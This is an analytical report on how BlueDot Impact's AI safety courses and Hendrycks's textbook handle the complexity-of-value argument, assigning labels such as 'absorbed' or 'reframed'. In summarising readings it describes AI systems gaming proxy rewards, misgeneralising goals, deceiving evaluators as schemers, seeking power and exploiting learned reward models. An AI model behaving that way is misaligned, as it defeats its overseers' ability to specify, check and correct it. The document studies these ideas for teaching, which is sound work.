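This passage is labelled "reframed" because the difficulty in its last sentence doesn't depend on how long a list of human values would be, and would remain even if someone produced a flawless one. If the passage had stopped after the second sentence, the label would be "superseded". The passage also wrongly treats a chatbot's knowledge as equivalent to a list that people can use, so it presents progress in understanding as if it had solved specification. The label records how a course handles the argument, regardless of whether it does so well.

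Readers also can't infer an author's reasons from a label. An author may leave the argument out because it seems false, because it seems too obvious to state, or because the course is short and a unit on current experiments is more useful to people looking for jobs. Some courses omit the argument but rely on its conclusion. For example, a lesson on RLHF may begin by remarking that nobody can write down a good reward function, which is the main practical lesson of complex values. Syllabuses also don't record what teachers say in discussion or what students end up believing, and authors revise them often, so a label applies only to a particular edition. Where authors have explained why they added or dropped a reading, the explanation is better evidence of their views than the reading list.

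## How do BlueDot's courses treat the argument?

BlueDot Impact is a British non-profit that runs free online courses in AI safety. Participants read set texts and discuss them in small groups led by a facilitator. Its alignment course began as a curriculum by Richard Ngo, a researcher who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, and BlueDot has rewritten it several times since. Over those rewrites, the question of why human values are hard to specify has become less prominent. The 2023 course absorbed the complexity-of-value argument and the 2024 course reframed it. The course that BlueDot now recommends to most newcomers appears to omit it, though the evidence for this is thinner. The published reading lists for the units on why alignment is hard include neither of Yudkowsky's two essays, on wishes and on the fragility of value.

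### The 2023 course

Ngo's commentary on the readings is the best guide to what the early course taught. In the edition of *AGI Safety Fundamentals alignment curriculum* that BlueDot replaced in early 2023, Ngo began the week on misaligned goals by claiming that "it's difficult to create reward functions which specify the desired outcomes for complex tasks". Participants then read Krakovna and colleagues on specification gaming. Ngo's claim comes close to the complexity-of-value argument because it covers complex tasks in general, not just a few badly chosen rewards. But it is weaker than Yudkowsky's claim, because a task can be complex in this sense without involving morality. In one exercise, Ngo asks what would go wrong if you used human feedback to train an AI to build a castle in Minecraft.

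BlueDot Impact's *Unit 2* of 2023, "Reward misspecification and instrumental convergence", combined this material with readings on learning from people, which Ngo had placed two weeks later. Much of the core list forms a sequence. Hand-written rewards go wrong, and two OpenAI posts describe learning a reward from human judgments instead. Learned rewards also have limits. One of the posts is about a model that writes summaries, and Ngo had asked participants to explain a graph from that work in which the summaries eventually got worse as the model optimised the learned reward harder. A third approach, inverse reinforcement learning, infers what people want from what they do. The unit included an example of it, followed by an essay on why it doesn't remove the problem.

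That essay is "The easy goal inference problem is still hard", by Paul Christiano, one of the developers of RLHF. Christiano imagines having unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do in every situation. This is the "easy" version of the problem because neither data nor computation is an obstacle. It is still hard to work out what the person wants, because people make mistakes. Somebody who loses at chess probably wanted to win, but a program that assumes people always get what they want would conclude that they wanted to lose. The program needs a model of human error, and nobody has a good one.

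A post by Stuart Armstrong, which Ngo listed as further reading, makes the difficulty more exact. Write a person's behaviour as

π = p(R),

where R is what the person wants and p is the process that turns wants into actions, mistakes included. Let R give the top score to whatever the person actually does, and let p maximise that score perfectly. This pair reproduces the behaviour π. So does −R combined with a p that perfectly *minimises* the score. No amount of data on behaviour can distinguish these pairs from the true one. Preferring simple explanations doesn't help either because, as Ngo summarised the point, the simplest combination of preferences and biases need not be the accurate one.

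This argument differs from complexity of value because it applies even to a person who wants only one thing, as the chess player shows. But it also implies that values are hard to specify, and it covers the case that Arbital left open, a short instruction telling an AI to learn values from human data. Christiano's essay gives a reason to doubt that anyone knows how to write that instruction. Ngo used this doubt to motivate the course's following weeks, on supervising AI at tasks that people struggle to judge. He wrote that inferring human values is probably too hard for imitation and RLHF to solve reliably.

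The unit's most general claim about objectives comes from another Christiano essay, "What failure looks like". Its first half argues that machine learning makes people better at getting what they can measure, which increasingly differs from what they want. For example, a policy can reduce reported crime without preventing crime, or raise reported satisfaction without helping people live well. The claim covers measurable targets in general, so the 2023 unit counts as absorbed under the test of whether any simple objective would do, although neither Ngo nor Christiano bases the claim on how long a description of human values would be.

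The unit also replaces the claim that value is fragile, which Yudkowsky needed to explain why an almost correct goal would still lead to disaster. Ngo's curriculum drew instead on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's idea of instrumental convergence, which holds that almost any goal gives an AI reasons to seek power and resources. BlueDot's 2023 list covers the idea with a paper on why optimal policies tend to seek power. If the idea is right, a wrong goal is dangerous because of what the AI does to pursue it, and the size of the error hardly matters. A course can therefore argue that misspecified rewards could lead to catastrophe without claiming that value is fragile. But instrumental convergence applies to ambitious goals pursued over long periods, so it does little to show that a system with a limited task and a slightly wrong reward is dangerous.

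BlueDot Impact's 2023 *Unit 3*, on goal misgeneralisation, gets the label "reframed". Its first reading is subtitled "Why Correct Specifications Aren't Enough For Correct Goals". In one of the experiments behind that reading, DeepMind researchers rewarded an agent for visiting coloured spheres in the right order. During training, an expert that knew the order moved around the same space, and the agent learned to follow it. The researchers then replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, and the agent kept following even as it lost points. "Visit the spheres in this order" is a short and correct specification, so the goal's complexity did not cause the failure.

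The argument does not reappear in BlueDot Impact's *Unit 8*, which is on agent foundations, the theoretical research programme that MIRI led. The unit covers idealised agents, decision theory, reasoning under logical uncertainty, diagrams of an agent's incentives, and cooperation between AI systems. None of its core or optional readings has human values in its title. The closest to the argument is a paper by Krakovna and colleagues on side effects, which starts from the observation that a designer has to specify what an agent should *not* do as well as what it should do. This is the Outcome Pump's problem on a small scale. Krakovna and colleagues give the agent extra reward for remaining able to carry out other tasks later, rather than listing the prohibitions, so it has a reason not to break things that somebody might need.

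Few participants can have studied the agent foundations unit closely. Reynolds's *AI Safety Summary (Q1 2023 Cohort)* lists it as the alternative to a default final week on governance, and BlueDot later estimated that only 44% of participants in the March 2023 course attended the last session of the learning phase. This report labels the unit "omitted", and the course did not lose a treatment of complex values when BlueDot dropped the unit in 2024.

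The core readings in *Unit 1* of BlueDot's more advanced course, Alignment 201, begin with Yudkowsky's 2022 essay "AGI ruin: a list of lethalities", which states the argument explicitly. One of its forty-odd points is that people's real values are too complicated to write out by hand and also too complicated to teach an AI correctly on the first attempt. Yudkowsky concludes that a first attempt should not aim at them. He would have no basis for that advice without the claim about complexity, so the unit gets the label "kept", although most of his other points do not depend on the claim. Christiano's partly dissenting reply is also a core reading. Both pieces had been further reading in Ngo's introductory curriculum.

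### "What is AI alignment?" and the 2024 course

In 2024 BlueDot reorganised its main course around a guiding question for each unit. The third unit, on RLHF, has the question "Why do AI systems today mostly do what we want?", which presupposes that present methods usually work. The later units cover extending human feedback to more powerful models, stopping models from gaming that feedback, studying their internal workings and measuring their risks.

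*Unit 2* of BlueDot Impact's 2024 course presents the case that alignment is hard, with seven core readings and twenty optional ones. It begins with *What is AI alignment?*, a March 2024 BlueDot essay by Adam Jones, who worked on the curriculum. Jones defines alignment as "making AI systems try to do what their creators intend them to do" and separates it from what he calls moral philosophy, or "determining what intentions would be 'good' for AI systems to have".

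This division assigns the content of human values to moral philosophy and leaves alignment the task of getting a system to follow its creators' intentions, whatever they are. Jones says the philosophical part is hard because people have argued about the meaning of "good" for millennia and have conflicting interests. But disagreement is different from complexity. Philosophers still dispute hedonism, which takes one sentence to state, and everyone might agree on a set of values that takes a million pages to write down. Yudkowsky claimed that even one person's values take a long description.

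Jones's essay doesn't bring complexity back in when it explains outer alignment. He describes a person who wants to make a company valuable and gives an AI the proxy goal of raising the share price. Training leaves the AI with a third goal, perhaps to get newspapers to report that the price has gone up. Outer misalignment means the proxy differs from the person's true goal, and inner misalignment means the AI's goal differs from the proxy. In the outer case, the AI hacks the stock exchange and the price rises, but the company is worth no more than before. Jones also describes raters who reward answers that merely sound correct, and social media companies that maximise engagement when they want advertising revenue. In all three cases somebody chose a poor proxy, but nothing in the essay implies that every short objective would be a poor proxy for human values, so it doesn't meet the test for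 "absorbed".

One of Jones's examples also blurs the distinction between outer and inner misalignment. He illustrates inner misalignment with an AI that is rewarded in training when positive news articles appear, and later hires journalists to write them. But if the articles earn the reward, they are the proxy by his own definitions, and the failure is an outer one. Jones does acknowledge that many failures are difficult to classify. He adds that a system may not pursue its reward at all, and that future AIs might not have a specified reward function.

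There is a good case for defining alignment by intent. An assistant that tries to do what its creators intend would not blow up a building to move someone's mother out of it, since nobody intends that. Developers could then get useful and safe behaviour without agreeing on a theory of the good. But the explosion is unintended because of everything else the person cares about, so the complexity remains in what the AI must know about its creators' intentions. In his curriculum, Ngo had asked participants directly whether "what the human wants" means what people say, what they think, or what they would think after much longer reflection. Jones's definition leaves this open. He quotes rival definitions that refer to values, including OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's, and says there is no strict consensus on the terminology.

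Other core readings focus on the AI's motivation. In "Why alignment could be hard with modern deep learning", Ajeya Cotra compares humanity to an eight-year-old who has inherited a huge company and must hire an adult to run it. The candidates include saints who want to help, sycophants who want the child's approval, and schemers with plans of their own. All of them do well on the tests a child can set. The schemers understand what the child wants, and a perfect written statement of the child's interests would not change what they do. The 2024 unit gets the label "reframed" because the difficulty would remain even with a perfect specification. Nate Soares's "Four Background Claims", another core reading, claims that highly intelligent AI will not be beneficial by default. This claim follows from orthogonality and does not require values to be complex.

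It is unclear how "Intro to AI Safety", a video by Robert Miles, treats the argument. One participant writes in the blog *Blue Dot AI Alignment Course* that Miles explains why it is so hard to specify goals. If he argues that any list of goals leaves out something people care about, then part of the unit also absorbs the argument. The "reframed" label would still apply, because Cotra's reading presents motivation as a separate difficulty.

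BlueDot Impact's October 2024 course left out "technical moral philosophy", or research on finding good optimisation targets for advanced AI. In a note on topics the course did not cover, BlueDot describes this as a particularly vague area with limited research, and says that it overlaps with agent foundations, which also had no unit in the course. The examples it gives include Anthropic's work on letting members of the public help write a model's principles. BlueDot had used the same passage in a note for an earlier 2024 edition. The omission reflects a judgment about how much usable research exists. The label "superseded" does not apply, because BlueDot did not say that language models had solved the problem.

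### How BlueDot chose its readings

The table tracks six readings across Ngo's curriculum, the 2023 and 2024 courses, and the first unit of Technical AI Safety, BlueDot's current course for people with a technical background.

| Reading | Ngo's curriculum | 2023 course | 2024 course, Unit 2 | Technical AI Safety, Unit 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specification gaming | Core | Core | Optional | Core video on the same subject |
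| The easy goal inference problem is still hard | Core | Core | Optional | Not listed |
| What failure looks like | Core | Core | Optional | Optional |
| Goal misgeneralisation: why correct specifications aren't enough for correct goals | Optional | Core | Optional | Not listed |
| Why alignment could be hard with modern deep learning | Optional | Core in one version | Core | Core |
| What is AI alignment? | Not yet written | Not yet written | Core | Core |

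In 2024 BlueDot moved the readings that presented the specification argument to the optional list. At the same time, it moved the main reading on goal misgeneralisation, which supports the rival argument about the motivation problem. A loss of confidence in the specification argument would not explain both moves. BlueDot made these changes as it compressed two units of theory into one and replaced several specialised readings with an overview that it wrote itself.

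BlueDot's account of its own methods also suggests practical reasons. In *Curriculum development retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)*, Jones (2024) reports that participants gave core resources an average of 4.35 out of 5 across 6,118 ratings. The average across all 8,400 ratings was 4.27, which implies about 4.1 for resources outside the core. Of the core resources, 91% averaged more than 4, and videos scored higher than text. BlueDot removed an article on the chipmaker Nvidia that had scored 3.7. It kept some other low-scoring readings because it found no substitutes that covered the same points better. It also wrote its own introduction to supervising powerful models because it could not find a good one.

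Jones gives mostly teaching-related reasons for changing the curriculum. Some sessions were too heavy, some texts were too difficult, and the reading took longer than estimated. Very low ratings came in roughly equal numbers from people who found a text too easy and people who found it too hard. Jones also says the course is for people who want to work in technical AI safety research, which favors current techniques over older arguments. By BlueDot's measures, the March 2024 course worked. Attendance at the last session of the learning phase rose from 44% to 74%, and the share of participants who submitted a project rose from 17% to 36%. These figures don't measure whether participants understood why alignment might be hard or could tell a good argument for it from a bad one.

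The retrospective doesn't mention the goal inference essay or explain why it moved. Jones found that any given further resource was rarely read by more than 20 participants, but he excluded former core readings from that count because they would have skewed it. The essay probably lost most of its readers when it moved to the optional list, but BlueDot's figures don't show how many.

### The current courses

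The landing page for BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety* lists the techniques covered, including RLHF, interpretability, evaluations and control. The course's readings on why alignment is hard are in *Unit 1*, under the heading "Building AI safely is hard". The six core items include Jones's essay, Cotra's essay, a report on recent models that exploit flaws in how people score them, and a video called "Specification Gaming: How AI Can Turn Your Wishes Against You". The video is from Rational Animations, a YouTube channel that also animated Yudkowsky's story about the Outcome Pump, and the video's title keeps the language of wishes.

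The unit is labelled "reframed", mainly because it keeps both Jones's definition and Cotra's account of saints, sycophants and schemers. The video may also make the argument part of a general warning about wishes, as its title suggests, but the title alone is not enough to tell. The optional list includes "Why Would AI 'Aim' To Defeat Humanity?", in which Holden Karnofsky argues that training by trial and error could give AI systems aims that nobody intended, partly because the people judging them make mistakes.

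The second unit has a lesson called "Teaching AI right from wrong", which seems a natural place to discuss what values contain. BlueDot Impact's *Unit 2* lists the lesson's core readings as an explanation of RLHF, an article on RLHF's problems, and a video about an accident with GPT-2, an early language model. OpenAI researchers were training the model on human ratings when a coding mistake reversed the sign of the reward. The raters had been told to give sexually explicit text very low scores, so the model learned to produce it. This example is the nearest thing in the course to fragility, because it shows that a tiny error can spoil an objective. But the researchers only had to correct the sign, and the accident would have happened just as easily with a simple goal as with a complex one.

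The next lesson, BlueDot Impact's *Unit 2*, is about supervision. It includes core readings on a general approach to AGI safety, directions for research, and whether human feedback can keep up with complex tasks. The optional readings cover debate between AI systems, training strong models under weak supervisors, and scheming. Here, as in Ngo's later weeks, a good objective is hard to supply because people are limited as judges. Ngo had motivated that work partly by arguing that human values are hard to infer. The reading lists for Unit 1 and these two lessons include neither Christiano's essay nor a replacement for it, and the limits of human judgment are reason enough to study supervision without the essay.

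AGI Strategy is BlueDot's general course, and its page reads "Most people start here". The outline of an earlier 2026 version, on BlueDot Impact's *Unit 1*, begins with the question "What future do you want?" Participants who try to answer it may well find that a short answer leaves out a lot, which was Yudkowsky's point about wishes. But the published titles don't show whether the lesson draws that conclusion or only asks participants what they hope for.

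In that version, Unit 3 of BlueDot Impact's course covers threats. Its core readings are about catastrophic scenarios, bioterrorism, AI-enabled coups, different ways of classifying the threats, and whether AI systems could defeat humanity if they tried. The last reading is another essay by Karnofsky, who deliberately leaves aside why they would try. Participants then choose among topics such as power concentration, pandemics and the gradual loss of human influence. Unit 4 is about preventing dangerous training, and its core readings are an open letter calling for an international treaty and an essay on a government-led AI project. None of these titles is about specifying values. The label for this version is "omitted", though a reading on catastrophic scenarios could make the claim in passing.

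BlueDot Impact has since revised *AGI Strategy* again, and the September 2026 outline adds lessons called "Loss of Control", "The technical challenge" and "Examining the objections". Any of these could contain the argument, and the title "The technical challenge" resembles that of the technical course's unit that teaches specification gaming. The outline lists no readings, so any label for this version would be a guess.

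The choice of readings matters more as the courses grow. In early 2025, when the 2024 alignment course was running its last five-day rounds, AI Safety Fundamentals' *AI Alignment Fast-Track* advertised a network of more than 2,000 alumni. The page for BlueDot Impact's *AGI Strategy* now lists both 12,000 people trained and "10,000+ alumni", and the technical course's page lists more than 10,000 since 2022. These totals seem to include BlueDot's courses on other subjects, while the 2,000 came from its AI safety courses alone. Even so, most of BlueDot's AI safety participants probably enrolled after it stopped requiring Christiano's essay on why human goals are hard to infer.

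## How does the textbook "Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society" treat it?

In *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (2025), Dan Hendrycks distinguishes getting an AI to do what its operators want from working out what it ought to do, much as Adam Jones did in his BlueDot essay. Hendrycks gives the second question, which BlueDot's 2024 course left out, a chapter of nearly eighty pages. A machine learning researcher who directs the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, he wrote the book for university students, including those who have never studied AI or philosophy. CRC Press sells it in print and offers the electronic version free.

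The book contains most parts of the complexity-of-value argument, but they are far apart and the name never appears. The book covers the difficulty of stating goals under "proxy gaming", its term for optimising a measurable stand-in for a goal at the goal's expense. The "Alignment" section is about deception and power, and the discussion of what people value begins 130 pages later. "Absorbed" is the best label for the book as a whole, though "omitted" is also defensible.

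### Why proxies fail

In chapter 1, Hendrycks describes four ways to lose control of an AI: proxy gaming, goal drift, power-seeking and deception. Developers rely on proxies because much of what people want from a system is hard to measure. Krakovna and colleagues call the resulting kind of failure specification gaming. Hendrycks's examples include the boat race they describe and a bounty that French officials in Hanoi offered for rat tails in 1902. Residents cut off the tails and released the rats, and some bred rats for the bounty.

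Another example comes from a simulation of cars joining a motorway. The aim was to keep the average commute short, but the system's score depended on the average speed of the cars. It learned to stop cars from joining. Some invented numbers show why. Suppose that nine cars are travelling at 100 km/h and a tenth is waiting on the slip road. If it stays there, the average speed is

(9 × 100 + 0) / 10 = 90 km/h.

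If the tenth car joins and everyone has to slow to 80 km/h, the average speed is 80 km/h. If it is kept out, the other nine travel at 100 km/h and the stationary car lowers the average only to 90, so the proxy is higher with the car kept out. Over ten kilometres, however, letting it in gives all ten drivers a journey of 7.5 minutes. Keeping it out gives nine of them a journey of six minutes, but the tenth never arrives, so the average journey time grows without limit.

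The real goal in this example, a short average commute, takes no longer to state than the proxy. The example therefore shows a badly chosen measure, but it is not evidence about whether human values are complex.

Hendrycks generalizes from the example of a boat-racing AI. If it is tricky to say exactly what we want from that system, he argues, it will be much harder to capture human values in every possible situation. He adds that philosophers have been trying for millennia, so "a precise and flawless characterization is not within reach", and developers might always have to rely on proxies. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the boat's designers could simply have rewarded finishing the race. Long disagreement among philosophers doesn't show that values are complex, either. The passage gives good grounds for thinking that nobody has an adequate specification, but weaker grounds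 for thinking that no short one exists.

An almost identical passage appears in *Rogue AIs*, a forum version of part of a 2023 paper by Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside. Its example is a Soviet nail factory that supposedly made tiny, useless nails when officials counted them and giant, useless ones when officials weighed them. The book uses a different example but makes the same claim about human values. GPT-4 was already available when the paper came out, but its fluency did not lead the three researchers to drop the claim.

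### Could designers just choose a better proxy?

In Chapter 3, Hendrycks responds to the objection that the designers should have picked a better proxy. He argues that some gap between proxy and goal is often inevitable, and he describes three sources of it.

Hendrycks calls it a structural error when a measure leaves out things that people value. YouTube, for example, used to judge videos by watch time, and some creators responded with misleading titles and increasingly extreme material. The company later gave watch time less weight and added other measures. Hendrycks concludes that reflecting more of what people value requires more proxies, and that somebody then has to specify exactly how to trade them off. As long as an AI's goal is a simple proxy that doesn't reflect everything people value for its own sake, an optimiser can exploit whatever is missing.

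This is the closest the book comes to Yudkowsky's argument. It assumes that people value many things, as Frankena's list suggests, and explains why leaving some of them out is harmful. YouTube is a slightly odd example, though, because the only omitted value Hendrycks names is what advertisers would accept, which is a commercial interest of the company. His remark about everything people value for its own sake is much broader than the example.

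Gaps between a proxy and the goal also arise because supervisors are limited. They may have too little time, too few cameras or mistaken beliefs, and a neural network that stands in for them may be too small. The textbook gives the example of a robot hand that only seemed to grasp an object. Finally, a proxy may fail to adapt. Robbers change their methods after a bank improves its security, and a fixed target for an AI likewise gets easier to game over time.

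Only structural errors depend on people having many values, since limited supervision and fixed targets would cause trouble even if people valued only one thing. Without the chapter's discussion of structural errors, Hendrycks could still explain why developers can't simply choose a better proxy, and his arguments about deception and power would not change. The book therefore fails the test for "kept".

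Hendrycks also makes a weaker claim than Yudkowsky about the fragility of value. He thinks the popular version of Goodhart's law is too simple because it suggests that proxies either work or fail. In his view, some proxies hold up better than others, and how well they hold up depends on the optimisation pressure, which is the total effort that has gone into maximising the proxy. This pressure grows with the system's ability, its incentives and the time it has. He warns that a very powerful agent could pursue a flawed goal to an extreme without regard for human life. But he doesn't argue that a description of human values with 5% missing would lead to a worthless future, and his account doesn't need that argument. His position seems more defensible, given that nobody has shown when small errors are fatal.

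### What if a model learns the values?

In the same discussion, Hendrycks acknowledges that machine learning models may one day represent people's values much more fully. He expects that their reliability as proxies would then depend largely on how well they resist adversarial attacks, which use inputs designed to cause errors in a neural network. In a well-known case, researchers altered a photograph of a cat too slightly for people to notice, and a classifier labelled it guacamole.

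He shows how this works with a very small classifier. It multiplies each of ten inputs by a weight of +1 or −1, adds up the results to get a score s, and converts the score into a probability that the input belongs to class A:

p = e^s / (1 + e^s).

The original inputs give a score of −3, so p is about 5%. An attacker may change each input by 0.5 in either direction. Raising the inputs with positive weights and lowering the others adds 0.5 to the score ten times, so the score becomes −3 + 5 = 2 and p rises to 88%. (One altered input has a misprint in the book's table, but the calculation is right.) With a single input, the attacker can do much less. In Hendrycks's example, a change of 0.5 moves p only from 88% to 82%.

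Many small changes to a model's inputs can add up to a large error, and an attacker can make more of these changes when the model has more inputs. A model that rates how good outcomes are would have an enormous number of inputs. An AI searching for the highest-rated outcome would be doing what the attacker does, whether or not it intended to deceive anyone. Hendrycks warns about this when discussing AIs that train or monitor other AIs, and says that attackers have historically had the easier job.

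This is the book's best answer to Barnett's proposal to use a model's answers as a "human value function". The analogy with image classifiers has limits, because an attacker can change an image's pixels at will, while an AI planning in the real world can only choose among outcomes it can bring about. The weakness also doesn't depend on values being complex, since cat classifiers have it too. Hendrycks in effect argues both that simple objectives leave things out and that learned objectives may be easy to exploit even when they leave nothing out.

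### Understanding without caring

Hendrycks begins section 3.4, "Alignment", by dividing the subject into control (influencing what an AI tends to do and making it less hazardous) and machine ethics (making its conduct good for other people and society). The section covers control, and most of it concerns AIs that deceive their evaluators or seek power. That material would apply equally to an AI with a very simple goal.

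The textbook also states the motivation problem directly. Hendrycks distinguishes three kinds of empathy in response to the suggestion that AIs will become ethical as they come to understand human emotions. Cognitive empathy is the ability to work out what somebody thinks or feels, emotional empathy is sharing the feeling, and compassionate empathy is being moved to help. Psychopaths are often good at cognitive empathy and use it to manipulate people. An AI could also be extremely good at it without having the other two kinds. In chapter 1, he makes the same point about sociopaths and concludes that training AIs to understand human values better wouldn't by itself stop them from pretending to be aligned.

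The comparison with human psychopathy shows that someone can understand values without caring about them. Trained AI systems have no counterpart to the causes of psychopathy, so the comparison can't be used to estimate how often this would happen in them. Hendrycks says only that it may be possible, which is all the comparison supports.

In the conclusion to chapter 3, he adds that an AI could acquire other goals even if developers specified theirs perfectly. Training might give it a different goal, or it might come to value a means as an end, as people sometimes do with money. Section 3.4 on its own would therefore get the label "reframed".

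On the book's website, *Conclusion* sums up the chapter by saying that "we do not know how to instill our values robustly" in AI systems, cannot predict future systems and cannot reliably evaluate them. The word "instill" suggests a problem of motivation, but in the printed book, the paragraphs under that phrase explain that proxies are too simple and supervisors too limited. A student who read only the online summary would miss the part of the chapter closest to the complexity-of-value argument.

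### Laws, genies and judges

Chapter 6, on what AIs should aim at, opens with seven goals that many people find attractive. For example, AIs should do what you tell them, do what is fair, or do what would make people happy. Many of these goals conflict, and Hendrycks says this should challenge anyone who thinks the problem has a simple solution. The conflict does challenge that view, but it doesn't show that every simple goal is wrong, since a hedonist would keep the one about happiness and discard the rest.

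Hendrycks makes the point better when he discusses Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. The first law forbids a robot to injure a human being or let one come to harm through inaction. Hendrycks asks what the robot should do about a patient who will die of an infection unless a limb is amputated, since the law forbids both injuring the patient by amputating and letting the patient die. He also asks whether the robot must stop people from smoking or from hurting each other's feelings. Applying the word "harm" takes a great deal of judgment that the law doesn't contain. Yudkowsky's story about the Outcome Pump has the same lesson, and Hendrycks concludes that no set of rules or axioms can guarantee the safety of future AIs.

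He then considers the law, which is a much longer set of rules. Lawmakers and judges have refined it over many generations, and in democracies it arguably represents what citizens want, but it still leaves a lot out. In the United States, a bystander generally has no legal duty to rescue a stranger, even when the rescue would be easy and safe, and publishing instructions for making bombs can be legal. An AI that aimed only to obey the law could therefore do a lot of harm without breaking it. This is some evidence that an adequate description of human values would be long, since even centuries of drafting have not produced one. The evidence isn't conclusive, because lawmakers leave some gaps deliberately so that people can make their own choices, and they never set out to write down everything that matters.

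Hendrycks separates misinterpretation, where an AI takes a command too literally, from gaming, where it finds a way around the command. He illustrates misinterpretation with Stuart Russell's example of an AI that is asked to cure cancer and gives people tumours to experiment on them, and compares this to wishing on a genie. He thinks language models have made misinterpretation less likely. Some researchers used to worry that AIs would lack ordinary human concepts, but models trained on human text respond to what people mean roughly as another speaker would. He adds that the models' concepts may still have rare quirks that an attacker could exploit.

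Hendrycks sets aside the worry that AIs would misunderstand people, but not the claim that values are complex. This resembles calling the argument "superseded", but Yudkowsky denied in a 2024 note that the worry was ever his point.

Hendrycks says gaming remains a danger. Governments have been writing tax laws for 6,000 years, and people still avoid taxes. Part of his remedy is to use standards as well as rules. A speed limit is a rule, while a ban on "unreasonable" driving is a standard. The British provision against "abusive" tax arrangements is also a standard, because it leaves a judge to decide what counts as abusive. Such a standard can be short only because the judge already knows a lot about taxes and fairness. It is like a short program that calls a large model, since both depend on the knowledge they draw on. If an AI is the judge, the standard is only as good as the AI's judgment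 and its willingness to apply it.

### Wellbeing and preferences

Hendrycks next considers AIs that aim directly at human wellbeing. He describes three theories of wellbeing, which differ sharply on whether values can be compressed, and presents all three as possible goals for an AI. If the goal is to satisfy preferences, someone must also decide which preferences count, and he distinguishes three kinds of preference.

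| Theory or kind of preference | What the AI would promote | Does it accept that values resist compression? |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasure over pain | The greatest balance of pleasure over pain | Denies it: one quantity is enough |
| Objective goods | Several things that are good for people whether or not they want them | Grants that there are many values, but not that the list must be long |
| Preference satisfaction | Whatever people want | Sidesteps it: people supply the content |
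| Revealed preferences | What people's choices suggest they want | Sidesteps it, but must separate wants from mistakes |
| Stated preferences | What people say they want | Sidesteps it, but inherits their errors and biases |
| Idealised preferences | What people would want if they were well informed and thought clearly | Sidesteps it, but must define the ideal conditions |

Someone who believes the pleasure theory might still need a long program to tell a machine what pleasure is. The objective goods theory is closest to Frankena's list.

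The preference theories are what Arbital called "meta" solutions, which refer back to human beings and so can be short. Hendrycks connects revealed preferences with inverse reinforcement learning and covers three of its problems. People choose badly when they have false information and when their will is weak. An AI could also manipulate their choices, which may be easier than giving them what they originally wanted. The first two problems are versions of the point about human error that Christiano made in BlueDot's 2023 reading.

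Developers now mostly use stated preferences, since RLHF relies on people's judgments of a model's answers. In chapter 3, Hendrycks warns that these judgments can differ from what the same people would prefer with more time and fewer biases. Using idealised preferences would correct for that, and resembles Yudkowsky's 2011 recommendation that an AI learn human values and then reflect on them. But it is difficult to decide what counts as "well informed" and "clear-thinking". Two reasonable ways of idealising the same person's preferences could give different answers, and somebody has to choose between them.

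### The moral parliament

The last main topic of chapter 6 is what an AI should do under moral uncertainty, when nobody is sure which moral theory is right. Hendrycks suggests that developers might deliberately make an AI uncertain, so that it avoids confident decisions that would be disastrous according to some theories. One simple approach, "My Favorite Theory", is to follow whichever theory seems most likely. Another is to rate each option under every theory and weight the ratings by how likely each theory is. This requires a common scale, and it is unclear, for example, how many units of pleasure equal one broken promise.

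A moral parliament avoids that comparison by simulating a democratic process. In the usual version, each theory gets delegates in proportion to its probability, and the delegates bargain and vote. Suppose an AI gives 60% probability to the theory that only pleasure matters and 40% to a theory on which freedom and knowledge matter too. The delegates rate three futures, each on their own scale:

| Future | Pleasure delegates (60) | Freedom and knowledge delegates (40) |
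|---|---|---|
| Brains set to maximum happiness | 100 | 0 |
| A free and learned society with ordinary pleasures | 30 | 100 |
| A free and learned society with much greater pleasures | 80 | 80 |

The AI makes the happy brains under "My Favorite Theory". It does the same under majority voting, because 60 delegates can outvote 40. Hendrycks also covers proportional chances voting, where an option with 60% of the votes has a 60% chance of winning. If each side votes for its favourite, the pleasure delegates can expect 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 30 = 72, and the others 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 100 = 40. Both sides do better with the third future, which gives each 80, so they have a reason to agree on it. Neither side has to convert its ratings into the other's units.

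Such a parliament partly protects against fragility, because leaving a value out of one theory does less damage if delegates from another will defend it. But no delegate will defend a value that every theory omits, and whoever chooses the theories and their probabilities is still specifying values. The parliament therefore makes a mistaken simplification less dangerous without settling whether values are complex.

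### The index, the references and the website

The book's index has no entry for complexity of value, fragility, orthogonality, Yudkowsky or Bostrom. It has entries for Russell and for "value pluralism", the view that there are many basic values. The page listed for value pluralism is in the discussion of economics, before the theories of wellbeing.

Hendrycks cites Bostrom several times and draws on his *Superintelligence* for instrumental goals and for the "treacherous turn", where an AI behaves well until it is strong enough to stop. Bostrom's book also discusses at length how to give an AI human values, but chapter 3 of the textbook doesn't use that discussion. The cancer example and the comparison with tax law come from Russell's *Human Compatible*. The reference lists for the chapters on catastrophic risk, AI fundamentals, single-agent safety, safety engineering, complex systems and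 governance contain nothing by Yudkowsky. They include a 2012 paper by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, who then worked at the institute that became MIRI. Hendrycks cites it for the idea that power combines resources and intelligence.

The recommended readings for chapter 3 begin with "Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails", a paper on how proxies fail in brains, institutions and evolution. Hendrycks takes much of his account of proxies from it. His introduction says he wants to replace people's implicit ideas about AI risk with "explicit, time-tested models" from established disciplines such as engineering, economics and biology. That aim gives him a reason to prefer a journal article to a blog post about a time machine, regardless of what he thinks of the post's argument.

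The argument may also be scattered because mostly different people worked on chapters 3 and 6. Hendrycks credits eight people with major contributions to chapter 3 and five with major contributions to chapter 6, and only Jeremy Hadfield is on both lists.

The online edition, *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics and Society*, has the same eight chapters and adds appendices on subjects such as normative ethics, utility functions and reinforcement learning. No section title mentions the complexity or fragility of value. The site also advertises a course with its own curriculum. The course's teachers may assign other texts, so the label given here applies only to the book.

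### Absorbed or omitted?

The case for "omitted" begins with the little space the claim gets. In a main text of nearly 500 pages, the general statements about human values and simple objectives take up a few paragraphs, and most of the examples concern a particular badly chosen measure. Hendrycks also hedges, writing that simple metrics "may exclude" much of what people value, and that trouble arises if objectives are simple *and* fail to reflect our most important values. A hedonist could accept all of this and still hold that pleasure is a simple objective that does reflect those values. Chapter 6 even presents hedonism as a serious candidate. On this reading, the book teaches that measurement is hard but not that human values have no short description.

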